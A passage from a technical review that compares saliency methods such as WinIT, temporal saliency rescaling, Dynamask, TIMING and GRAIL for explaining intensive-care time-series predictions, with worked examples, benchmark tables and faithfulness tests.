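WinIT then averages each cell's scores over the predictions in a window of $N$ steps, starting with the prediction at the cell's own hour. With a window of three, lactate at hour 2 scores (0 + 0 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.17. With a window of two, it scores 0 because the window ends before the risk rises.

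Leung and colleagues tested this on two simulations with three features and 80 steps. In Spike, the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one particular feature. In Delayed Spike, it changes two steps after that spike. Only one of the 240 cells is correct in each series. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Method | Spike | Delayed Spike |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT, window of 10 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
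| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| Occlusion | 0.187 | 0.005 |

On Delayed Spike, FIT ranked the correct cell 168th out of 240 on average, which is worse than a random order. Augmented occlusion, which replaces a value with one drawn from real data, almost always ranked the correct cell first on Spike, but its average rank for that cell fell to 26th on Delayed Spike. Rankings from DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network, hardly changed between Spike and Delayed Spike, and neither did those from the other methods that trace a prediction back to earlier inputs.

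Some middling scores make a method look worse or better than it is. With a single correct cell, the area is 1 if that cell ranks first and at most 0.25 if it ranks second. Integrated gradients ranked it about third because they also highlighted later spikes in the same feature. Dynamask gives many cells nearly identical scores, so its result depends on how the evaluation treats ties. Its area on the State simulation dropped from 0.278 to 0.038 without interpolation between points on the curve.

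The delayed test suits WinIT because its ten-step window easily covers a two-step delay. Its performance rose until the window reached three steps and then levelled off, as expected with a delay of two. The delay in patient records is unknown, but results on MIMIC-III also improved with longer windows before levelling off. This would be consistent with the model sometimes reacting late, although averaging over more predictions may help for other reasons.

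WinIT is biased too, toward the hour when a measurement changes. If lactate rises and stays high for six hours, a good generator predicts the later values from the first, so deleting them barely changes the model's prediction, and most of the importance goes to the hour when lactate rose. This helps with carried-forward values, because the copies should score close to zero. It is less useful for checking whether the model responds to how long lactate has been high.

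The simplest sign of a delayed effect is a cell whose score is near zero with a one-hour window but substantial with a window of several hours. A method that compares only neighbouring predictions will miss that cell.

### A new map every five minutes

Yadav and Subbian compared the 14 methods on a model that predicts, every five minutes for a week, whether circulatory failure will begin within the next 12 hours. Failure means a lactate above 2 mmol/L together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with a drug that supports the circulation. The data come from HiRID, a database of more than 33,000 intensive care admissions at the University Hospital in Bern, where monitors recorded most vital signs every two minutes. Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) defined the task in *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, where they put these records on a five-minute grid and filled the gaps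 by carrying earlier values forward.

Yadav and Subbian trained a version of Crossformer, a transformer that groups neighbouring time steps into segments, and masked its attention so that it could not use later time steps. With 231 features and 2,016 steps, one map contains 465,696 scores, and a separate map for each prediction brings the total to about 939 million per patient. Six of the methods use gradients or closely related quantities, four replace values, and the others are FIT, RETAIN, Dynamask and ExtremalMask.

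Yadav and Subbian compared the maps for steps 199 and 200 in one patient and steps 1,099 and 1,100 in another. The gradient and replacement maps changed sharply between consecutive steps, only five minutes apart, although both patients were in circulatory failure throughout and their condition should hardly have changed. Gradient maps showed almost no importance before the current step. Maps made by replacing one cell at a time looked like random noise. Temporal integrated gradients, a version for time series, put most of the importance on one or two features at a nearly constant level. Yadav and Subbian also found no agreed way to combine the maps from successive steps into one account of the patient's decline.

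The comparison is weakened by its use of four steps when the patient was already in failure. The task has no labels during failure, so the model was never trained on what to output at those steps. Its outputs there could be erratic even if its predictions before onset were steady. Maps from the hours before onset would have been a fairer test.

Nor do different maps necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. Suppose a model looks at three hours of lactate and weights them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with the most weight on the latest. For the example patient, whose lactate was 0.1, 0.3, 2.0 and 1.5, integrated gradients with a zero baseline give:

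| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for the hour-3 prediction | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.20 | not yet seen | 1.30 |
| Map for the hour-4 prediction | dropped | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.53 |
| Change | -0.01 | -0.06 | -0.60 | +0.90 | +0.23 |

The brightest cell moves and the score for lactate at hour 3 halves, but the output rises by only 0.23. Both maps are exact. If a model gives most weight to the current hour, the peaks in its maps will always move forward as time passes.

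The bottom row is also a sound way to relate two maps. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any linear and complete method with a fixed baseline, such as integrated gradients, the change in the prediction equals the scores of the new cells, plus the changes in the shared cells, minus the scores of the cells that dropped out. A reader can therefore subtract the maps to see why the risk rose, but a large difference in one cell matters only as part of that sum.

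The subtraction has to match cells by clock time. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) stress this in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, their work on monitoring data centres. Subtracting the example maps by position in the window instead gives differences of 0.02, 0.51 and -0.30. These also add up to 0.23, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

Learned masks do not add up in this way, and Kim and colleagues found that subtracting two Dynamask maps gave misleading results. They instead treat the difference between the two predictions as the output of a single model and apply mask methods to it directly. WinIT combines predictions differently, by holding the cell fixed and averaging its effect over the hours that follow. The choice depends on whether the reader wants to explain a change or find measurements with a lasting effect.

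### An empty past can be correct

Results from the HiRID benchmark suggest that a circulatory-failure model may gain little from past measurements. Yèche and colleagues gave boosted decision trees only the values at the current step, and the trees reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.389. Four kinds of neural network with the full history reached between 0.326 and 0.368. Giving a transformer or a temporal convolutional network less history did not make it worse at this task. The current step does contain some older information, because it includes the last lactate result, however old that result is.

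Yadav and Subbian used a different network, so this does not prove that their empty maps were faithful. But the benchmark suggests a control. Shortening the history lowered the convolutional network's performance on respiratory failure, so that network uses earlier steps for this task. A working saliency method should therefore show importance reaching further back for respiratory failure than for circulatory failure. If the maps for both are empty at earlier steps, the method is probably at fault.

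The complaint that the maps hide early warning signs comes partly from mapping the wrong prediction. A map of a prediction made during failure need not show what raised the alarm six hours earlier, but a map of the prediction made at that earlier hour should.

RETAIN's map had the opposite fault, with nearly every feature bright once failure had begun. Yadav and Subbian call this a violation of causality, but it would be one only if the bright cells explained predictions made before the onset. RETAIN is also a separate network, so its map shows only how RETAIN predicts, not how the Crossformer does. *When Attention Fails*, a study of attention in high-dimensional clinical data, found that the attention weights for individual patients did not consistently fall on the same cells, which is another reason not to read much into one RETAIN map.

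### Should a map be smooth?

Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks, which use optimisation to fit a weight for each cell. For the two patients they examined, the maps from Dynamask and ExtremalMask varied less over time, and importance rose as the onset of failure approached. They take this as a sign that masks can capture early trends.

They judged the maps by eye and did not test the masks the same way as the gradient methods. A mask method produces one map for the whole stay, so there are no separate maps for adjacent predictions to compare. The smoothness they praise is from one column to the next within a single map.

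Dynamask's penalty on abrupt changes favours smooth maps whatever the model does, and it can even create an early warning. Suppose only hour 3 matters, so the true importance over four hours is 0, 0, 1, 0. We look for the scores that minimise the squared error from these values plus the squared differences between neighbouring hours:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True importance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
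| Smoothed scores | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The smoothed scores rise for two hours before anything happens. The effect may be weaker in practice, because Dynamask fits its mask to the model's predictions rather than to a known answer, but a smoothing penalty would by itself make importance build up before an event. An easy check is to refit the mask without the penalty. If the build-up disappears, the penalty probably caused it.

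Smoothness is also a poor standard for this task, because a new lactate result changes a carried-forward series in a single step and the definition of failure has a threshold at 2 mmol/L. When a result of 2.3 replaces one of 1.8, a good model's prediction should change at once, and so should its map. A large change in the map is more suspicious when the record and the prediction barely change.

There is some quantitative evidence on models that predict at every step. Kim and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict decompensation on MIMIC-III and explained the change between adjacent predictions. They removed either the 50 highest-scoring or the 50 lowest-scoring cells, and recorded how far the output moved in total, in thousandths:

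| Method | Movement, highest 50 removed (more is better) | Movement, lowest 50 removed (less is better) | Correlation of scores with effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.9 | 17.8 | 0.40 |
| WinIT | 19.6 | 29.2 | 0.21 |
| ExtremalMask | 16.7 | 29.9 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.4 | 33.6 | 0.17 |
| Dynamask | 11.7 | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| FIT | 3.4 | 35.5 | 0.06 |

Dynamask did worse than integrated gradients on all three measures. ExtremalMask did better on both removal tests, but its scores matched the size of the effects less well. These results don't support a general preference for masks, although neither mask method was designed to explain a change between predictions.

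SWING is Kim and colleagues' own method, a form of integrated gradients whose path runs through the patient's earlier records instead of starting from zero. Its lead may not carry over to other settings. Rajkumar and colleagues compared five methods on 50 predictions from simulated data-centre temperatures and did not find SWING superior.

Yadav and Subbian's proposal has since become more cautious. According to *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask*, the usual masks are fixed and don't show their uncertainty. The paper's method switches off parts of the network at random and measures how much the mask varies. This would show which parts of a smooth map are stable, but a stable mask can still be wrong.

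### Scores for hours that have not happened yet

Yadav and Subbian report that, with methods that replace values, some saliency maps gave importance to measurements taken after the prediction. They treat this as a weakness of those methods, which let later measurements influence the explanation of an earlier prediction.

A strictly causal model makes this impossible. Its prediction at step 199 ignores step 200, and occlusion, gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give an ignored cell a score of zero. A nonzero score therefore means that the model is not causal or that someone has set up the explanation incorrectly. The position of the scores helps to tell which:

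| Where the future scores appear | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Up to a fixed boundary shortly after the prediction | The prediction shares a segment with later steps |
| Within one occlusion window of the prediction | The window covers both sides, and every cell in it gets the same score |
| Anywhere, and different on every run | Randomness left on in the network, such as dropout |
| Anywhere, and the same on every run | A missing attention mask, or a map of the wrong prediction |

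In the Crossformer, a mask that hides later segments does not hide the rest of the current one. If each segment holds six steps and the first begins at step 0, step 199 falls in the segment covering steps 198 to 203, so a prediction at step 199 could draw on measurements from the next 20 minutes.

The model's accuracy is another reason to check for a leak of future data. Yadav and Subbian report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.68, compared with 0.35 for the benchmark's transformer on the same task. A better architecture may explain the difference, but so might a leak. A leak should also make the gradient methods give scores to future hours, but they do not report such scores. The published maps are not enough to confirm or rule out a leak, though the noise-like maps from single-cell replacement fit better with dropout left on, because random changes in the output would scatter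 scores over past and future alike.

Anyone with the model can check in a few runs whether a prediction uses later data. The tester first runs the same record twice to confirm that the outputs are identical, then replaces everything after the chosen step with another patient's data. The prediction at that step should not change beyond rounding error. For a model with segments, the tester repeats this for one prediction at each position within a segment, because a prediction at the last step would pass even if the others use later data.

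The replacement should be made in the raw record, before the gaps are filled. Linear interpolation can put part of a noon result into an 8 a.m. cell. A causal model can then pass every test on the finished grid even though its 8 a.m. prediction uses a blood test not yet taken. To check for this leak, one can change the noon result in the raw record, rerun the whole pipeline, and see whether the 8 a.m. prediction changes.

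## Methods that separate the hour from the measurement

Ismail and colleagues' benchmark proposed Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR) as a remedy. TSR scores the hours first, then the measurements. Some later methods search for the fewest cells (each one measurement at one hour) that reproduce a prediction. Others change the path that integrated gradients follow, and others score blocks of cells or learned concepts.

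### Scoring the hour first

TSR is a procedure around an existing saliency method $R$, which can be any of those described so far:

1. Compute the ordinary map $R(X)$.
2. For each hour $t$, set every measurement in that hour to zero and compute the map again. The hour's score $\Delta_t$ is the total absolute change over the whole grid.
3. For each hour that scores above a threshold $\alpha$, set one measurement at a time to zero, compute the map again and add up the changes in the same way. This gives a score $\Delta_{i,t}$. Measurements in the other hours get zero.
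4. Multiply the two scores:

$$R^{\text{TSR}}_{i,t} = \Delta_t \times \Delta_{i,t}$$

Ismail and colleagues combined TSR with plain gradients on the temporal convolutional network. These are the areas under the curves:

| Measure | Middle box, gradients | Middle box, with TSR | Moving box, gradients | Moving box, with TSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision-recall | 0.331 | 0.399 | 0.225 | 0.335 |
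| Precision | 0.328 | 0.381 | 0.229 | 0.326 |
| Recall | 0.457 | 0.471 | 0.394 | 0.456 |

DeepSHAP was the best method without rescaling, with precision-recall areas of 0.344 and 0.288. The example maps also look clearly better after rescaling, except those from SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP. Both add random noise to the input, so two runs of either method give different maps even when nothing has been masked, and TSR counts that difference as importance. Using the same noise in every run should help.

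The figures in the table pool all the cells in the grid, so they don't show how much of the gain came from separating the measurements within an hour and how much came from lowering the saliency of the unimportant hours.

### Does the second mask cover a cell or a row?

Step 3 above is only one reading of the published algorithm. The algorithm's text describes masking feature $i$ at time $t$, but its formula, $\overline{X}_{i,:} = 0$, sets the feature to zero at every hour. Under the formula, each measurement has the same feature score in every hour, so the map is a column of feature scores multiplied by a row of time scores.

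A map like that cannot show different measurements mattering at different times. Suppose a model adds up lactate at hour 3 and heart rate at hour 1, and ignores everything else. If both values are 1, the row reading with integrated gradients gives this map:

| Feature | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1 | 0 | **1 (false)** | 0 |
| Lactate | **1 (false)** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
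| Sodium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hours 1 and 3 both matter, and so do heart rate and lactate, so all four hour-measurement combinations get high importance. The cell reading marks only the two correct cells.

The supplement to the benchmark suggests that Ismail, Gunady and colleagues meant the cell reading. It describes a variant that needs less computation and explicitly masks whole rows. Its estimate of the main algorithm's computation also includes a separate set of feature masks for each hour, which would be pointless if the masks covered rows. *TS Interpretability Benchmark*, their public code, keeps the TSR scripts in a folder for the handwritten-digit experiments, apart from the main benchmark. Anyone who uses those scripts, or another implementation, can check what the code masks by running it on the two-cell model above. If the saliency map highlights four cells, the code masks rows.

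### Rescaling can reverse the order of two cells

The cell reading also has a problem, which appears when we apply it to the gated unit from earlier. The numbers here are our own calculation. With the gates fixed, setting a cell to zero removes that cell's integrated-gradients score and leaves the other scores unchanged. Each $\Delta_{i,t}$ is therefore the size of the original score, and each $\Delta_t$ is the total for the hour, which is 2.295 for hour 3 and 0.370 for hour 4.

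| Cell | Integrated gradients | After TSR |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, hour 3 | 1.80 | 4.131 |
| Heart rate, hour 3 | 0.36 | 0.826 |
| Lactate, hour 4 | 0.30 | **0.111** |
| Sodium, hour 3 | 0.135 | **0.310** |
| Heart rate, hour 4 | 0.064 | 0.024 |

Lactate at hour 4 scored more than twice as much as sodium at hour 3 before rescaling, and about a third as much afterwards. TSR multiplies every score in an hour by that hour's total, which makes the bright column brighter but leaves the proportions within it unchanged.

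Precision still rises. If lactate at hour 3 is the only correct cell, its share of the total importance goes from 66% to 76%, entirely because the scores at hour 4 are lower. The share cannot exceed 78%, which is lactate's share of the importance at hour 3. In a trained network, masking one cell can change the scores of others, so TSR may be able to separate the measurements within an hour. This is less likely the closer the network is to linear.

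With plain gradients, TSR measures how much removing a cell changes the gradients in the rest of the grid, which can be very different from how much the cell contributed to the risk. The gated unit's gradients do not depend on the patient's values, so masking never changes them and every TSR score is zero.

TSR also makes recency errors worse. In the earlier example, with forget gates fixed at 0.9, the first hour of a 48-hour record kept 0.7% of its gradient. If integrated gradients shrink by the same factor, so does the hour's total, and the product of the two falls to 0.005%. So TSR is a poor choice for a plain LSTM unless the unscaled map has passed a check on its early hours.

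Leaving out the final multiplication avoids the reversal. A display could show each hour's total and, separately, each measurement's share of it. Readers would then see that sodium accounts for 6% of the total in an important hour and lactate for 81% of the total in a minor one.

### What rescaling costs

A grid of 28 features over 48 hours needs one original map, 48 maps for the hours and up to 1,344 for the cells, or 1,393 in all. If each map is an integrated-gradients map with 50 steps, one patient takes about 70,000 gradient evaluations. Skipping the less important hours, grouping measurements or masking whole rows reduces the cost:

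| Version | Maps per patient |
|---|---|
| Every cell | 1,393 |
| Measurements in groups of four | 385 |
| Cells in the five highest-scoring hours only | 189 |
| Whole rows and whole columns | 77 |

The last version is the variant from the supplement that needs less computation, and it produces the false cells shown above. Scoring only the top hours is usually a better way to reduce computation, provided the first step finds the right hours.

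*WinTSR* (2024) adds time windows to temporal saliency rescaling (TSR) and tests the result on five time-series models, including one foundation model. On intensive care records, Yeo and colleagues found that TSR was only slightly better than integrated gradients.

### Masks that keep as few cells as possible

Dynamask, the learned-mask method of Crabbé and van der Schaar, does not need a first map. It gives every cell a weight $m_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1, hides the cells with low weights and adjusts the weights until the network's prediction survives with as little of the record showing as possible. The weights minimise

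$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a \,\lVert \text{sort}(M) - r_a \rVert^2 + \lambda_c \sum_{i,t} |m_{i,t+1} - m_{i,t}|$$

The first term is the error, the distance between the model's predictions on the original record and on the partly hidden one. The second term sets the size of the mask by sorting the weights and comparing them with a list $r_a$, in which a chosen share $a$ of the entries are ones and the rest are zeros. This comparison also pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The optional third term penalises jumps between neighbouring hours, which causes the smooth build-up described earlier. To find the smallest sufficient mask, the user fits masks of increasing size and stops at the first whose error is below a tolerance.

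On the gated unit, with hidden cells set to zero for simplicity, the best masks of each size are:

| Cells kept | Output (full record: 2.72) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate at hour 3 | 1.80 | 0.84 |
| The same, plus heart rate at hour 3 | 2.16 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus lactate at hour 4 | 2.46 | 0.07 |
| The same, plus sodium at hour 3 | 2.60 | 0.02 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the mask keeps three cells and drops sodium. This addresses the bright column more directly than TSR does, because sodium's weight doesn't rise just because it shares an hour with lactate. But sodium's weight of zero depends on the tolerance. At 0.05, the mask would include sodium with a weight close to 1, the same as lactate's.

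A near-binary mask therefore shows which cells are enough for the prediction, but little about how much each contributes. On the hand-written function that adds up the squares of a few cells, Dynamask's recall area was 0.58 when few features mattered, against 0.14 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients give each of those cells exactly its square, which is its actual contribution. Their recall is lower because cells with small values get small scores.

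Redundant measurements are a harder case. If an alarm depends on the higher of lactate and heart rate, and both are at 2, keeping either one preserves the output. The smallest mask contains only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. A reader could easily conclude that the other measurement was normal or that the model ignored it.

### What goes in the hidden cells

Dynamask normally replaces a hidden value with an average of the same measurement over nearby hours, not with zero. For a window of $W$ hours on each side, the altered value is

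$$m_{i,t}\, x_{i,t} + (1 - m_{i,t})\, \mu_{i,t}, \qquad \mu_{i,t} = \frac{1}{2W+1} \sum_{t'=t-W}^{t+W} x_{i,t'}$$

Another version averages only past values, which suits models that predict as the data arrive. In both versions, the replacement stays close to the patient's own range, so it is usually more realistic than a sudden drop to the average.

Dynamask can miss a value that is abnormal but steady. If lactate is 5.5 mmol/L for the whole window, the average that replaces a hidden cell is also 5.5, so hiding the cell changes nothing. The error term then gives no reason to keep lactate in the mask, even if lactate is the only input the model uses. Carried-forward values are constant by construction, so this will come up often in intensive care records. Refitting the mask with a fixed replacement, such as a healthy value, shows whether it has missed a steady abnormality.

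ExtremalMask uses the same kind of blend but, as Jang and colleagues describe it, also learns the replacement values. This removes the need to choose a window or a fixed value, but the replacements can then carry the information needed to reproduce the output. On the gated unit, an optimiser could hide all twelve cells, replace lactate at hour 3 with 3.02 and everything else with zeros, and reproduce the output exactly with a blank mask. The fit therefore needs a further penalty to keep information out of the replacements, and the map depends on that penalty's strength. Printing the learned replacements next to the mask would reveal the problem.

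Neither kind of mask shows whether a value raised or lowered the risk. Jang and colleagues also report that recent mask methods tend to give zero importance to inputs that counted against the prediction. If a patient's predicted risk is high, a normal creatinine that lowered it might not appear on the map.

Both methods run an optimisation for every record. Yeo and colleagues fitted four Dynamask masks per patient, covering 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the cells. They also tried to adapt ExtremalMask to models that read lists of events. Its maps were close to random, which they attribute to the adaptation, and they left it out of their comparison. Results from filled-in grids may therefore not carry over to event-based models.

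### Integrated gradients with part of the record held still

TIMING, Jang and colleagues' method, stays closer to integrated gradients. The ordinary method scales all the cells up from zero together, so it never examines what one measurement does while others are already at their real values. TIMING holds randomly chosen stretches of the record at their real values and scales only the rest. If $M$ is 1 for the cells that move and 0 for those that stay, the path is

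$$\alpha\,(M \odot X) + (1 - M) \odot X, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

A cell's score is its integrated gradient, averaged over the random choices in which the cell moves. The default settings use 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours, each within one measurement. Keeping whole segments preserves more of the record's shape over time than keeping scattered cells.

The earlier model that outputs the smaller of two inputs shows what changes. For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients gave all the credit to $x_1$. Now suppose we hold each input still half of the time:

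| What moves | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | 1 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ | 1 | not scored |
| Only $x_2$ | not scored | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 |

The second input now gets some credit, because the output would fall if it alone dropped far enough. But the scores add up to 1.5, and the output rose by only 1. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this loss of completeness. If someone subtracts two maps to explain a rise in risk, the differences no longer add up to the change in the prediction.

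Jang and colleagues prove that TIMING only needs to draw a new random mask at each step along a single path, so it takes about as much compute as ordinary integrated gradients. They measured a run time of 0.04 seconds per patient on MIMIC-III.

TIMING does little about bright columns. The gated unit's gradients are the same everywhere, so TIMING and integrated gradients give identical maps, with the same multiplier for every measurement in an hour. Holding values fixed also doesn't always make the intermediate records more realistic. If TIMING holds the diastolic pressure fixed while it scales the systolic pressure, the path can include the same impossible reading of 120 over 130 that occlusion produced earlier.

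### Scoring blocks instead of cells

A patient's grid has too many cells to compute exact Shapley values. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) still scores each cell separately but reduces the sampling error. It switches the cells to their real values in a random order, then in the reverse order, and averages the two results. If inputs interact only in pairs, one order and its reverse give the exact answer. A 28-by-48 grid still takes 1,345 runs of the network per order, or about 86,000 with the default of 32 pairs of orders. TempShap normally explains a forecast's error, and in that form it needs the true outcome, so it cannot explain a live alert. Zhao and colleagues tested it on climate, electricity-transformer and exchange-rate data.

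The alternative is to score fewer, larger units. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) builds these units, called blocks, from the data. It first groups measurements that depend on one another across the training set, using a statistic that also detects nonlinear relationships. Within each group, it then splits the record being explained at the times when the distribution of its values shifts. Each block is therefore one group of measurements over one stretch of time. The method estimates a Shapley value for each block by replacing absent blocks with average values.

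For the example patient, the method might put heart rate and lactate in one group, leave sodium on its own, and cut the record after hour 2. The gated unit then has four blocks:

| Block | Hours 1–2 | Hours 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate and lactate | 0.055 | 2.524 |
| Sodium | -0.0015 | 0.141 |

Exact scores for the blocks take 16 runs of the network, compared with 4,096 for single cells. Grouping also avoids dividing credit arbitrarily between linked measurements, which was the problem with haemoglobin and haematocrit. But the top block no longer shows that lactate contributed nearly five times as much as heart rate, so grouping is too coarse for finding out which measurement in an hour mattered.

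Kim and Park tested the method on movement sensors, electricity transformers, share prices and heart traces, but not on intensive care records. On the transformer data, it reduced 896 cells to about 24 blocks. Scoring each measurement separately while cutting time the same way lowered the score on a removal test from 25.9 to 18.2. Using equal time windows instead of data-driven cuts lowered it only to 23.3, so grouping the measurements mattered more than where time was cut. The method also recovered planted patterns better than the methods it was compared with, but Kim and Park note that they planted the patterns in blocks, which may favour it.

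In the heart-trace experiment, the blocks are too coarse for the map to separate one part of a heartbeat from another. Each trace has 1,000 samples over ten seconds, and a segment has at least 100 samples, so no block is shorter than one second, which is about the length of a heartbeat at rest.

### Regions that clinicians already name

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the parts of a heartbeat that cardiologists recognise (the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave) as units. It adds age and sex as further units, scored on the same scale as the trace.

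GRAIL also replaces a removed region with a generated trace instead of a flat line. It describes each region by a few features, such as level, trend and peak. It then draws typical values for those features and uses them to generate a trace that joins smoothly to its surroundings. To score importance, it computes Owen values, a form of Shapley value that keeps the features of one region together when switching units on and off.

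Menadjiev and colleagues tested explanations on 40 heartbeats for a model that detects left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that cardiologists read mainly from the QRS complex. When they added age and sex to the explanation, the expected region ranked first in 32.5% of cases, down from 57.5%. Age ranked first in 62.5% of cases and had a larger average score than any region of the trace. The explanation became less like a cardiologist's reasoning because it now showed how heavily the model relied on age, which a saliency map covering only the time series would not show.

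The evidence for GRAIL's faithfulness depends on how the tester removes a region. On the annotated heart traces, the rank correlation between GRAIL's scores and the model's response was 0.83 when the tester regenerated regions as GRAIL does, and 0.37 with cruder replacements. On one set of simulated signals, the figures were 0.87 and -0.18. Menadjiev and colleagues report both figures because a method tends to do well when the test removes evidence the way the method does. Their checks also show that the generator inaccurately estimates how uncertain its replacements are.

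The full calculation takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat. A network trained to imitate it is about a thousand times faster but less faithful. GRAIL also works much better with annotated regions than with regions it finds itself. In the latter case, the first correlation on heart traces fell to 0.50.

An hourly table has no ready-made segments like the P wave of an ECG, so someone would have to choose its regions. Organ systems are an obvious candidate, and ten systems over six eight-hour periods would give a manageable 60 blocks. Yeo and colleagues sort their 135 variables into ten such groups, but they put 24 of them in two groups. Lactate, for example, counts as both cardiovascular and metabolic. Shapley values require each cell to belong to only one block, so the analyst would have to assign lactate to one system and note that choice on the map.

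### Concepts in place of cells

Yeo and colleagues' Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder explains a prediction through patterns that recur across patients. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's internal activations from only a few dictionary entries at a time. Researchers developed the technique mainly to study language models.

The clinical network stays frozen throughout. For each recorded measurement, it produces an internal list of numbers, and the autoencoder places these lists on a grid of hours and variables. It learns 1,280 dictionary entries, which Yeo and colleagues call concepts. Each concept has two parts:

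- **Variables.** A concept reads at most five variables and helps rebuild the internal numbers of at most three.
- **Time windows.** A concept can be active in up to four bell-shaped windows, or "islands", whose position and width the autoencoder works out for each patient.

A concept might cover low blood pressure and a drug that raises it, during one night of the stay. A language model then labels each concept based on the records in which that concept is most active.

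The dictionary describes what the network represents, and much of that may not affect a given prediction. Yeo and colleagues therefore train a second component to choose 64 windows per patient. It learns to choose windows that reproduce the network's output on their own and whose removal weakens the prediction.

This design limits bright columns because each concept can cover only a few variables. However, 64 windows that overlap at one hour could together still cover most of the 135 variables. Filled-in values are less of a problem because the method uses only measurements that staff recorded.

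The restriction on variables also makes the explanations faithful. Without it, the score on a removal test fell by 58–75%. The time windows and the organisation by organ system had little effect on that score and mainly made the concepts easier to read. With both, 91.9% of a typical concept's weight stayed within one organ system, compared with 36.9% without them.

Some of that tidiness comes from the training, which penalizes concepts that span more than one organ system. If the clinical network combined sodium and heart rate in a way that made no medical sense, this penalty would push the autoencoder to split the combination into two sensible-looking concepts. An auditor looking for such faults should train a second dictionary without the penalty and compare the two.

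The dictionary is also an incomplete copy of the network. The cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original internal numbers ranged from 0.83 to 0.91, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After retraining from scratch, matched concepts shared 77% of their variables. The method did best on a removal test for four of the five clinical networks, but not for the fifth, STraTS, which mixes variables too early for the dictionary to separate them. The method needs access to the network's internals and a new dictionary for each network, but the same dictionary can be used for every patient.

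### Which method for which failure

A single-cell map is still the most direct way to find which measurement in an hour mattered, and WinIT is still the natural choice for delayed effects. Several entries in the table below follow from the formulas and worked examples above, and no one has tested them on patient records.

| Method | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Saliency Rescaling | Unimportant hours that look too bright; bright columns, if masking one cell changes the scores of others | Bright columns in near-linear networks; recency errors, which it magnifies |
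| Dynamask | Bright columns; maps that mark too many cells | Steady abnormal values; redundant measurements; no signs; importance smoothed into neighbouring hours |
| ExtremalMask | As for Dynamask, without a fixed replacement value | Redundant measurements; no signs; replacements that may carry information |
| TIMING | Inputs that integrated gradients miss because another input limits the output | Bright columns; impossible combinations of linked values; scores that do not add up |
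| GroupSegment-SHAP | Credit divided arbitrarily among correlated measurements | Which measurement or hour mattered within a block; unrealistic replacements |
| GRAIL | Unrealistic replacements; reliance on age or sex that a map of the series hides | Detail within a region, in its main scores; no ready-made regions for hourly tables |
| Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder | Scores for values nobody measured; importance scattered over unrelated cells | Whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild; faults that the organ-system penalty may tidy away |

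## Testing a map before anyone relies on it

The usual way to check a map's faithfulness on patient records is to remove the highest-scoring cells and measure how much the prediction changes. But every cell in a filled grid must hold a value, so the tester has to replace each removed measurement with another value. Published rankings of saliency methods depend heavily on the replacement values used.

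### What counts as removing a measurement

Suppose lactate is average at hour 1, rises to 2 at hour 2 and is not measured again, so the filled row reads 0, 2, 2, 2. Suppose also that the model's score is simply lactate at hour 4. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give all the credit to hour 4, the cell the model reads. WinIT gives it to hour 2, when the information arrived. Both maps are defensible, but a removal test will fail at least one of them:

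| How the tester removes a cell | Drop after removing hour 4 | Drop after removing hour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Set that cell to zero | 2 | 0 |
| Set that cell to the previous value | 0 | 0 |
| Set that cell and all later ones to the previous value | 0 | 2 |

The last rule is common on MIMIC-III. Leung and colleagues call it END and compare it with two alternatives:

| Strategy | What it replaces for each marked cell | Maps it favours |
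|---|---|---|
| END | The cell and every later value of the same feature | Those that mark early hours |
| STD | The same, but only until the feature has moved by more than one standard deviation | Those that mark long steady stretches |
| STD-BAL | The same as STD, in order of importance, up to a fixed total of replaced cells | Those that mark brief changes |

On their grid of 28 measurements and 48 hours, END replaces 1,316 of the 1,344 cells when a map fills the column at hour 2, but only 28 when it fills the last column. A map with a bright column therefore scores very well under END if the column comes early.

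Leung and colleagues removed each patient's 50 highest-scoring cells under END and measured how far the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.81. The drop was 0.020 for integrated gradients, 0.073 for FIT, 0.082 for Dynamask and 0.099 for WinIT. Integrated gradients tend to give the latest hours the highest scores on this task, so END replaced few cells for this method. WinIT also scores a cell by removing a feature from that hour onwards, which is nearly what END does.

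WinIT still ranked first under STD and STD-BAL, although its score fell to 0.076 under STD. The ranking of the gradient methods relative to occlusion and FIT changed. WinIT's lead also depends on the measure. When Leung and colleagues measured the average change in the prediction instead, WinIT scored 0.079 and Dynamask 0.076, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

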